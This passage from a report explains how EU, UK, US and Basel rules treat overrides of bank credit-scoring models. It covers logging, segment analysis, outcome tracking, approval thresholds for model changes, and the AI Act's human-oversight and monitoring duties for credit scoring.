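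Under the EBA's 2017 guidelines, which rank below the regulation, banks with many overrides should improve the model. Each bank should also set a maximum acceptable override rate for every model and monitor the override rate by calibration segment, meaning a group of borrowers for which the bank sets default estimates together. It should compare the model's performance before and after overrides. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to follow EBA guidelines, so the guidelines have more force than the US guidance but less than a regulation.

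The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and decides whether they may use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its guide to internal models explains how it interprets the EU rules for those decisions. The guide can't create new law, but a bank that ignores it may not get permission. The July 2025 edition added expectations for machine learning, including that banks justify a model's complexity and can explain its results. Such explanations can also help an officer avoid adjusting a company's rating for strengths it already reflects.

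### The UK's principles

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the requirement for banks with approved internal ratings to document overrides and analyse their performance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, added broader principles on model risk in its statement SS1/23. These principles have applied since May 17, 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, and they cover all of those banks' models, including those not used for this.

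The PRA includes overrides in its definition of post-model adjustments, alongside overlays. It expects a bank to record the reason for an adjustment, have someone independent review it in proportion to its importance, and plan how to fix the model if the adjustment makes up for a known weakness. These expectations suit overlays better than overrides of single loan decisions. It would be impractical to write a repair plan every time an underwriter overrides the model because an applicant has a savings account, but a bank could write one once underwriters have given the same reason 75 times.

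SS1/23 sets out expectations rather than rules, but the PRA, unlike the US agencies, has not promised banks that they can depart from it without criticism.

### The AI Act's duties for scoring individuals

Under the AI Act, a system that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score is high-risk unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. The category covers only natural persons, which excludes companies but probably includes sole traders, since they borrow in their own names. The Act also applies to suppliers based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so an American vendor that sells a scoring system to a French bank has to comply.

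The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8 that amends the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, shows that they had published one standard by October 2026, on quality management. Banks preparing now have to work out for themselves much of what counts as adequate logging and oversight.

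Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and a deployer uses it, so a bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both.

The Act requires the provider to design the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The Act doesn't require a reason code or a link to repayment. Six months is also far too short for studying overrides, because a bank that deleted its records then would have no override data to compare with the loan results.

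The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against trusting it automatically, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Office B, whose staff noticed errors but didn't feel able to act on them, would fall short on authority. A bank that let nobody overrule an automatic rejection might also fall short. But the Act doesn't require a person to review every application, and a bank could reserve the power to override for a central team.

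The deployer must also monitor how the system works, although banks can meet this duty through the internal governance rules they already follow. The provider must separately collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that providers still need a monitoring system and plan after the July changes, and that the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin. Override reasons would be useful evidence for such a plan, especially if the provider is a vendor that never sees the bank's files.

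Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank might therefore hesitate to add a variable that its officers have found, because the change could bring an old scorecard under the Act. This effect is unintended. The bank could keep the scorecard exempt for a while by changing its lending policy instead.

Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, consumers assessed by automated processing can ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision. Reviews that reverse a decline will appear in the log as low-side overrides. The bank should mark them, because people who know how to ask for a review may differ from other declined applicants.

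### Which model changes need approval

Getting a supervisor's permission can be the slowest step in using override findings to improve a model. In the EU, a bank needs permission to make a material change to a rating system that it uses to calculate capital requirements. It must notify the supervisor of other changes, some before they take effect and some afterwards.

In 2014 the EU set thresholds for model changes, based on risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's loans and other assets adjusted for risk. A change needed permission if it lowered the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5 percent, or those covered by the model by at least 15 percent. A cut of at least 5 percent in the risk-weighted assets covered by the model required two months' notice. The EBA has since worked on revising these rules, so a bank should check the current figures before planning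 a release.

Suppose a bank has €50 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, €4 billion of which depends on its small-business model. Developers use officers' overrides to find a missing variable, and the new version of the model lowers the €4 billion by 10 percent. That €400 million reduction is 0.8 percent of the total, so by the 2014 figures the bank would give two months' notice. A 20 percent reduction would need permission. Some changes, such as a new definition of default, needed permission whatever their effect on capital.

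These thresholds apply only to reductions in required capital. A model change that accounts for hidden risks officers have reported will usually raise required capital, so it may be approved faster than one that adopts officers' favorable view of low-scoring borrowers. Supervisors have reason to be cautious, since a mistaken reduction leaves the bank with too little capital, but the low scorers whom officers judged correctly must wait longer for the model to be corrected.

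The UK similarly requires the PRA's permission for some model changes and only notification for others. In both places, a model used only to decide who gets a loan doesn't need this permission. But a bank can't avoid the process by using unrelated models for capital and lending, because the ratings it uses to calculate capital must also play an essential part in its credit decisions.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a credit-scoring system requires a new compliance assessment, which the provider carries out itself. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A bank that expects to retrain on override loans every year could therefore describe that process in that assessment.

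The US guidance does not call for supervisory approval of a new credit model. The agencies say that validation generally comes before first use, but they accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank limits that use or monitors it more closely.

While the bank waits for permission to change the model, it can still let officers override the existing one and can revise its lending policy, as it did in the seasonal example.

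### The regimes compared

| Regime | Logging of overrides | Analysis by segment | Outcome tracking | Model revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance of April 2026 (not binding) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for overrides | Suggested for models in general | Suggested when results miss the bank's own thresholds |
| Basel standard (binding only through national law) | Required, with named approvers | Not specified | Required, separately for overrides | No rule specific to overrides |
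| EU capital rules (binding on banks with approved internal ratings) | Required, with the person responsible | By person in law; by calibration segment in EBA guidelines | Required for overridden loans | In EBA guidelines, when overrides are numerous |
| UK rules and PRA principles | Required by the capital rules | By person | Required by the capital rules | Expected when adjustments make up for a model's weakness |
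| EU AI Act (binding from December 2, 2027) | System events required, but not reasons for overrides | Not specified | Performance monitoring, with no separate test of overrides | Required if the system breaks the Act's rules |

None of these regimes requires a bank to find out whether applicants declined through high-side overrides would have repaid, either by buying their bureau files or by approving a random sample of these applicants.
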